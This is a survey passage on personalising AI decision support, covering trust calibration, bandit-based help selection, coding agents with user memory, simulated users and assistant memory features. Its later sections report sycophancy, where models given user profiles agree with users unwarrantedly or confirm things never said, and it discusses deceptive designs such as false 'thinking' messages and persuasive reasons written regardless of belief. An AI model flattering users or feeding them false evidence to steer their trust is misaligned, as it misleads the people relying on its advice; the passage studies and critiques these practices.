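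In the science experiment, the well-calibrated AI was only slightly more accurate than people (71% against 67%). By the same calculation, it would be right in 234 disagreements and wrong in 194, so counter-arguments could help even if they were only slightly better than random. These results may not apply to an AI that is far better than its user, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem in that case.

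A better rule would raise doubts only when someone accepts advice more often than their own and the AI's track records justify, since a trust rating isn't a forecast of the AI's accuracy. It could also consider how confident the person and the AI are about the current case, as Srinivasan and Thomason suggest.

The most direct approach is to estimate whether help will improve the decision. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing support in a given case as:

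value = chance of an error without support − chance of an error with it

Suppose people misjudge one email 30% of the time alone and 22% with the AI's help, and another email 45% of the time alone and 48% with help. The second email is harder, but help reduces errors only on the first. If the software can offer help only a limited number of times, it should choose the cases where help reduces errors the most.

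The researchers estimated these values from earlier participants' decisions. On a set of genuine and fraudulent emails, showing the AI's answer every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while showing it for up to 30% of emails raised accuracy to about 81%. A rule that showed support whenever the case looked uncertain never beat showing nothing. Like uncertainty, trust may help predict whether an explanation will be useful, but it doesn't measure that directly.

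In two user studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared this method with letting people ask for help themselves. People identified 80% of blurry images correctly with this method and 77% when they asked for help themselves, a statistically significant difference. For emails, the two methods worked about equally well, possibly because people followed only 85% of the advice they hadn't requested, compared with 96% of the advice they had.

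Srinivasan and Thomason's participants also learned the correct answer after every decision, which is rare at work. Without that feedback, people may judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, so a high trust rating could mean only that the AI has rarely disagreed with them. The software would also usually have to ask users for the rating, since trust was hard to estimate from the interaction record alone.

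### Learning what helps one person

A designer can also skip the trust rating and let the software find out by trial and error which kind of help works for each user. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem because it resembles a gambler choosing among several slot machines. The gambler can earn money now by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or try another that may turn out to be better. A contextual bandit also uses the details of each case to make its choice.

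Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that works this way. One version takes these steps for each new question:

1. For each kind of help, it finds the most similar earlier questions that this person answered with that help, and calculates how often they were wrong. With no record yet, it assumes 50%.
2. It subtracts a bonus from each error rate, which is larger for help it has tried less often.
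3. It offers the help with the lowest result.
4. It checks the person's answer and adds the outcome to its record.

Suppose that someone has answered 12 biology questions alone and got three wrong, and three with a language model's help and got one wrong. Their error rates are 25% and 33%. If the bonus is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of questions, the results are:

- alone: 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13
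- with the model: 0.33 − 0.23 = 0.10

The tool offers the model next because three questions are too few to rule the model out. If the person gets that question wrong, the model's figure rises to 0.30 (0.50 − 0.20), and the tool lets them work alone.

Eighty people tried Modiste. In one task, 30 people labelled 100 pictures of animals alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had degraded the pictures so that each kind of help was good for some animals and bad for others. People using the version described above made significantly fewer errors than those given any fixed kind of help, and fewer than those whose help was chosen by a majority vote across earlier users. But each group had only five people, and the task was designed to reward switching between kinds of help.

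The other 50 people answered 60 questions on maths, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Most did better with the language model, and Modiste did no better on average than always showing it. Personalising can help only when people need different things, and even then the benefit may be too small to justify the slower learning. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, a 2025 study of online tutoring, found that bandits that learned one policy for all students might do about as well as personalised ones, and might reach a good policy sooner.

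Srinivasan and Thomason object instead that Modiste assumes a person will keep using each kind of help in the same way. If a few bad answers make someone distrust the language model, the model's past record no longer predicts how they will use it. One remedy would be to add the person's current trust to the bandit's inputs.

### A bandit that says whom to trust

Henrique and Santos use a bandit to judge the advice itself. Their software sees the details of the case, the person's opinion and the AI's opinion, and estimates the best answer. It then marks each opinion as one to trust if it matches that estimate. One version scores each possible answer as follows:

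score = **θ** · **x** + √(**x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**)

Here **x** is a list of numbers describing the case and the opinions, **θ** holds the weights the software has learned for that answer, and **A** summarises the earlier cases in which it chose that answer. The first part predicts the reward, and the second is a bonus for exploring, which is largest when the case is unlike the earlier ones. If **x** were always the single number 1, the bonus would be 1 divided by the square root of the number of earlier cases.

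The researchers ran this on records from three older experiments and reported increases of 10% to 38% in reward. In one, doctors had diagnosed growths from colonoscopy videos. Converted from points to accuracy, the results were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 80% |
| Doctors with AI | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |
| Bandit using a neural network | 96% |
| Bandit using a decision tree | 75% |

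The 96% is impressive but may be too optimistic. The records contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 growths, in shuffled order, so each growth came up about 17 times, and the software learned the outcome of its choice each time. It may have partly recognised growths from details that stayed the same, such as the AI's confidence. The results also depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. The decision tree reached only 75%, and a different algorithm did best in each experiment.

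No live users saw the bandit's recommendations, so these results can't show whether people would follow them. The bandit is in effect a second AI adviser, and people would have to decide how much to trust it too. Henrique and Santos also count every reward the team misses as a failure of trust calibration, even when the doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis and shifting trust from one to the other would not have changed it.

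### Testing people with wrong advice

Two Harvard projects tailored AI help to the kind of person receiving it. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) asked people to prescribe medicines for fictional aliens during a 20-minute shift. They had the software give wrong advice on a few easy questions to see who accepted it. Responses to two such questions were enough to predict, with 92% accuracy, whether someone was in the half of participants who over-relied more on the AI. Adding personality traits and response times didn't improve the accuracy.

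For people who over-relied on the AI, the software then hid its advice when it was uncertain. This made them more accurate than several other policies did. The remaining participants did about equally well under all the policies. Swaroop and colleagues also found signs that people's strategies for using the AI depended on the kinds of help they had seen before, which supports the objection to Modiste.

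Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had people choose exercise plans for fictional clients. The software could show no help, an explanation alone, an explanation with an answer, or a button to request both. It learned from data on 142 people which option to use in each situation, taking into account factors such as how much the user enjoyed thinking hard. In tests with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to better decisions than the other kinds of support. A version trained to help people learn improved learning significantly more than the accuracy version in only one group, and only in the first test.

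This method's gains would probably be smaller with ordinary confidence estimates, because the software would hide some right answers and show some wrong ones. In both projects, the researchers labelled the AI "uncertain" exactly when its answer was wrong, so the software could identify which advice to hide. Buçinca and colleagues call this simplification unrealistic. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, therefore overstated the result when it announced in 2026 that the method had improved human-AI performance more than any other type of AI support in use today.

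### Who gets to see the reasons

Suppose two doctors get the same advice from an AI about the same patient. One rates their trust at 4 and sees the reasons for the advice, while the other rates theirs at 7 and sees none. The second doctor is just as responsible for the patient and may want the reasons just as much. The first doctor can object that the AI shows them only arguments for its own advice while they are deciding whether to believe it.

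The argument for giving explanations selectively is that constant explanations led to worse decisions, and an explanation that harms patients is a poor form of transparency. But Srinivasan and Thomason only tested always giving reasons in favour and always giving reasons against. They didn't test always giving both, which would be the obvious fair alternative.

A compromise is for the system to choose what to show first based on the user's trust, and let anyone open the rest. Not everyone would open it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking rarely asked for help when it was available only on request.

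The content of the explanations matters too. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose manipulating users by misrepresenting what the AI believes, but they produced the doctors' supporting reasons by telling GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it was correct. Doctors could therefore receive wrong advice along with a persuasive case for it. That was acceptable in an experiment with invented patients, but a real assistant should show reasons that actually bear on its answer. The trial with Llama came closer to this, because its reasons came from the model's own attempts at the question.

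Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. A forced pause would probably still work if users knew this, since they would still have to stop and think, but the false "thinking" message would not. That message, like a robot's deliberate failures, is false evidence used to correct someone's trust. The wrong advice in Swaroop and colleagues' test is also deceptive, so in medicine it would belong in training cases rather than real ones.

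The designer's own interests can also shape the rule. A company that sells a diagnostic AI may worry more about liability when doctors accept wrong diagnoses than about doctors rejecting correct ones, so it could set the software to raise doubts more often than is good for patients. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found that nine of the works it covered used systems that learned from data when and how to intervene, while six used fixed rules or thresholds. Almost none dealt directly with what such software should be allowed to do, and to whom. A rule such as "below 5, give reasons" is crude, but a hospital can read it and object to it, which is much harder with a policy the software has learned for each doctor.

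## Language-model agents that remember their users

Most of the user models described so far hold a few numbers and last for one session. A language-model agent can instead keep plain-text notes on what it has learned about someone and read them when that person returns. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for programmers. Its name combines "theory of mind" and "software engineering".

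The system has two agents. One writes the code. The other leaves the code alone and keeps three layers of notes about the user:

- complete records of earlier sessions
- a summary of each session, covering what the user wanted, how they communicated and which coding preferences they showed
- an overall profile that combines the summaries

The coding agent has two extra tools for working with the note-keeper. It decides when to use the first, which lets it ask about the user. It uses the second to report that the session is over, so that the note-keeper can update its notes.

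Suppose a user types "make me a website" and nothing else. A coding agent on its own would choose a programming language and start work. With ToM-SWE, the request could go through these steps:

1. The coding agent sends the request to the note-keeper and asks what this user is likely to want.
2. The note-keeper reads the overall profile. It describes a senior backend developer who prefers TypeScript, likes short answers, wants all questions at the start, and writes tests first.
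3. It can also search or read the older notes, up to three times by default. Here it finds that the user recently built a login system.
4. It replies with suggestions and a confidence score. The coding agent should use TypeScript, write the tests first, and ask now whether the website needs the same login system.
5. The coding agent asks that one question and builds the site.
6. Afterwards, the note-keeper summarises the session and adds anything new to the profile.

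(The profile comes from the paper's sample data, and the search result and suggestions are invented for the example.)

Because the work is divided, the coding agent doesn't have to read a long history while it programs. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, a single agent that did both jobs solved only 27%.

### What the tests of ToM-SWE measured

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions. Each profile combined a way of communicating with a set of coding habits and came with 20 past sessions from one developer. GPT-5 reworded the messages in these sessions to fit the profile more closely.

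The researchers paired the profiles with 500 issues from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software problems, and replaced each issue's description with a vague request. GPT-5 played the user: it was given the full description and answered questions as the person in the profile would. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed the issue's original tests.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, *ToM-SWE* solved 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for the same coding agent without a user model. Letting the coding agent search the raw sessions worked less well than *ToM-SWE* with all three models in the study. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%. Summarised notes therefore seem more useful than raw transcripts.

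The size of the main gap is surprising, because the tests check whether the code works, not whether it suits the user. Knowing how someone likes to name things, for example, can't make a test pass. More likely, the notes helped the coding agent get information from the user. Some simulated users answered only the first question in a message, and some refused to answer anything once work had begun. An agent that knows this can ask its most important question first.

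Part of the benefit doesn't depend on memory. On an older benchmark with vague requests but no past sessions, adding the second agent raised the share of solved tasks from 51.9% to 63.4%. A fixed instruction to ask the most important question early might have achieved some of the same gain for every user, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

The simulated users rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.62 out of 5 with the user model and 2.57 without it. With the user model, they were also more often highly satisfied with work that had failed (21.5% compared with 8.8%). The paper counts this as an advantage because the users were giving credit for clear communication and a sensible approach. In a real team, though, it could mean that people are pleased with code that doesn't work, which is a step towards over-reliance.

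In a field study, 17 professional developers used the system for three weeks on their own work. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after changes. The suggestions included adding tests for a new function and keeping an edit small. Many programmers would accept that advice from a system that knew nothing about them, and the study had no control group to measure how many. It also didn't measure whether the code improved.

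The user model is narrower than the ones in earlier sections. It records preferences and moods, but it doesn't estimate how much the user trusts the agent or how well they do particular tasks. If a developer accepts every suggestion because they are too busy to read them, the user model may record that acceptance as a preference.

### Does the profile have to be the user's own?

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, compared a developer's own profile with other people's, using 206 recorded sessions from 13 developers. Software turned 80% of each developer's sessions into a profile, a short file of instructions for the coding agent. The agent then redid the tasks from the remaining sessions while one language model played the developer and another scored the work out of 100. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the sessions.

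| Instructions the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| Based on this developer | 67.6 |
| Based on another developer, chosen at random | 67.8 |
| Based on all the developers | 68.4 |

Only the last set of instructions was significantly better than no instructions, and it worked just as well when it left out the developer's own sessions. So most of the benefit seems to come from advice that suits programmers in general.

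There may be an exception for people who do similar work repeatedly. On 12 tasks where the developer had at least six related sessions on record, their own instructions scored 5.7 points higher than the general ones. But these 12 tasks came from a single split, and with three to five related sessions, the general instructions scored 7.2 points higher.

These results don't directly contradict the ToM-SWE benchmark. Huang and colleagues started each task with the developer's real first message instead of a deliberately vague one, and gave the agent a fixed file instead of a note-keeper it could consult. But a working agent will receive real first messages, so their test is probably a better guide to how much a simple stored profile helps.

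The profiles also contain mistakes. Two doctoral students checked 91 statements from 10 of the profiles against the original sessions. Each judged 12% or 13% of the statements to be unsupported or contradicted, about one per profile.

### Knowing what a user needs and delivering it

An agent can have an accurate model of a user's needs and still fail to meet them. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 coding tasks from simulated users with particular needs, such as a shop owner who couldn't install software and a student who needed an explanation of the code. To pass, an agent had to solve the coding problem and meet all the user's requirements. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting did best, passing 48% of the tasks.

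The researchers varied the set-up with a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna:

| | Working code | Working code and all requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| User reveals requirements gradually | 24% | 19% |
| User states all requirements at the start | 26% | 20% |
| No personal requirements | 45% | – |

Telling the agent everything at the start made almost no difference, so finding out what the user wanted wasn't the main difficulty. Meeting the requirements also seems to have distracted the agent from the code. But the drop from 45% probably exaggerates the problem, because the tasks were chosen by looking for ones that GPT-6 Luna could solve normally but failed once the user had personal requirements.

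In the graded runs, GPT-6 Luna met the requirements of all four founders but only four of 15 managers. One founder wanted a list of changed files with reasons, which an agent can produce from its ordinary work. One manager wanted to know what users could now do and what they would see, but the agent reported only that its checks had passed.

These users state their requirements outright, but other benchmarks test whether a model can infer them. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses long real conversations, found that models have difficulty with information that people only imply and with preferences that change. *UserToolBench* (2026) hides the user's profile and makes the agent infer it from past interactions. For example, the agent shouldn't conclude that a user is vegetarian because they once ordered a vegetarian meal for a guest. The benchmark mainly covers stable preferences and leaves a full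 test of changing or conflicting ones to future work.

*ExPerT* (2026) estimates a user's expertise from how they word a question and how they type. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) asks the user a question first and estimates their expertise from the reply. Asking seems safer, because an expert may type a careless question on an unfamiliar keyboard, but people can misjudge their own knowledge.

Once a system has estimated a user's expertise, a simple instruction is enough to adapt its answers. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) uses an instruction to give novices step-by-step directions without jargon and experts brief, more technical answers. An estimate this coarse can help an AI choose its words, but it is a poor basis for deciding how to divide work between the AI and the user.

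### How closely simulated users match real ones

Most of these tests depend on a language model that plays the user. To check how realistic such users are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and had 31 language models play the same customers. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the people's behaviour, success rates and ratings. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-5, which played the users in the ToM-SWE benchmark, scored 72.4.

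The simulators were too helpful. They gave more details at the start than people did and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Telling a simulator how real customers behave made some of its habits more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

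The study warns that its findings may not extend to coding, but programmers also seem to be terse. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) drew on thousands of real messages to coding agents, and the most common type of user was an "Expert Nitpicker" who wrote short, casual, direct messages. The paper's simulated user copies this style and can inspect the agent's code before replying.

Huang and colleagues compared their simulated developers' follow-up messages with the real ones. A language model rated 60% of the simulated messages as containing all of the real developer's requirements and another 30% as containing some. But the simulator had a summary of everything the developer had asked for, so the comparison tests whether it passed those requests on. It doesn't test whether the simulator would react to a new mistake as the developer would.

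An overly helpful simulator would raise the scores of agents with and without a user model, so it can't easily explain the gap between them in the ToM-SWE benchmark. The consistency of simulated users is a bigger concern. If a simulated user always ignores the second question, an agent can score better by knowing this habit. A real person who is usually terse may still answer four questions when the work is important, so a user model would probably help less with real people.

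Unrealistic simulated users can also make training less effective. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing language model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Making the role-playing model larger didn't help in the researchers' automated tests.

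### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

Widely used assistants now keep user models too. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. Saved memories are specific facts that it keeps until the user deletes them. It can also draw on past conversations, and the details it remembers from them change as the software updates what seems useful.

Deleting remembered information can take several steps. If a user deletes a conversation, any memory saved from it remains, so they have to delete both. Turning saved memories off doesn't erase them. When a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past conversations, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the conversations in the user's history.

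According to a guide from AI Toolbox (2026), checked against OpenAI's help pages in September, users can read and edit a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, mark something as not to be mentioned again, and check which sources influenced a personalised reply. Some accounts lack some of these controls. The summary may also omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so correcting every line of it doesn't necessarily correct the whole user model.

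Claude can similarly search earlier conversations when a user asks and carry what it remembers into new ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can review and edit these memories or turn the feature off. Syracuse University tells its staff and students that memory reached all Claude users in March 2026 and is on by default. Claude's memory focuses on work, and Anthropic warns that it may not keep unrelated personal details imported from another assistant. Users can switch to an incognito mode for conversations they don't want saved to memory, as Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes.

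An update can damage an agent's user model as well as disrupt the user's habits. When Anthropic moved people to a new memory system in 2026, it let them export their old memories until 9 September in case Claude had lost any in the move.

An assistant with a memory doesn't always use it well. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences was still only 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

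### When a profile encourages flattery

A model with information about its user may become too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. This is unintended, unlike the earlier proposal to deliberately agree with people to keep their trust.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted the answers that gave no hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

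| Model | Such answers without user information | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from, which raised the rate by 2 to 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Llama 4 Scout's rate, by contrast, rose by 25 points with the user's conversations and by 15 with conversations unrelated to the user.

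Reddit readers can be wrong about who is to blame in a quarrel. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, which counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and tested 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

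A profile of a different person made little difference in that study, which suggests that the effect depends on the model matching the profile to the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests otherwise. For 58% of the questions that led to flattery, at least three-quarters of the profiles produced it, and only 5.5% of the questions depended on a few particular profiles. The two studies used different models and questions, so it is unclear which result is more general. If almost any profile has the same effect, deleting one sensitive entry won't make an assistant more candid.

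An assistant with memory can also agree falsely in a new way, by confirming something that the user wrongly claims to have told it. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this. In a team, such a confirmation could add a decision that nobody made to the record.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarising it differently, when a question may call for correction. Unwarranted agreement also rose less, by only 2.4 points, when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, although the profile's useful effects may have weakened as well. The model could also decide what is true before it sees the profile, then use the profile only to decide how to explain it. A design like ToM-SWE's could do this, because the coding agent chooses when to consult the notes, but the researchers haven't tested it.

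Better models may reduce the problem without any of this. GPT 5.1 showed no significant rise in the first study, and Claude 4.6 Opus showed hardly any in the second. But GPT 5.1 already took the writer's side in 41% of its answers when it knew nothing about them, so a small rise doesn't mean a model is candid.

### What a profile reveals, and to whom

A user model can contain things that the person never said. Jain and colleagues asked two language models to guess each student's political views from two weeks of the student's ordinary queries. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate according to 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45%. Some guesses may have been vague enough to suit many people, but a colleague or manager who read them might take them as fact.

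Notes about work can be just as sensitive. ToM-SWE's session summaries include the user's emotional state, and when the researchers analysed the field study, they labelled messages with words such as "frustrated", "confused" and "overwhelmed". A manager could read a year of such labels as a performance review. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work probably doesn't cover these labels, because they come from what people write.

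The controls that AI companies offer for workplace accounts mostly address other risks. OpenAI doesn't train its models on the content of business and education accounts by default, which protects an organisation's information from OpenAI. Employers with an enterprise account can turn off Claude's memory, according to Geekflare's *Claude Can Now Remember Your Work*, but that leaves the choice to the employer. Neither control limits what an employer may do with an existing profile.

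Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should use such profiles for surveillance, performance evaluation or other decisions with serious consequences. Zhou and colleagues recommend that ToM-SWE's users give explicit consent, know what the system stores and be able to delete it, and that designers restrict access to it. They also propose keeping the notes on the user's own device while the coding agent runs elsewhere. This protects users more than a promise to restrict access would, unless their employer owns the device.

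Huang and colleagues' reviewers found roughly one unsupported statement per profile, and letting people edit their profiles should help with this. Whether people will make the edits is less certain. Jain and colleagues let participants delete any query they wanted to keep out of the study, and only six did so, removing 14 queries in total. Lindley and colleagues cite research which found that people give AI models little feedback, and that the feedback is of low quality. Even after someone edits a profile, the software can draw the same conclusion again if the original conversations are kept.

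It may work better to show people an inference just before the AI uses it. Developers in the ToM-SWE field study saw each suggestion as they worked and could accept, change or reject it. They could correct a wrong guess about what they wanted before the coding agent acted on it, without searching through a settings page.
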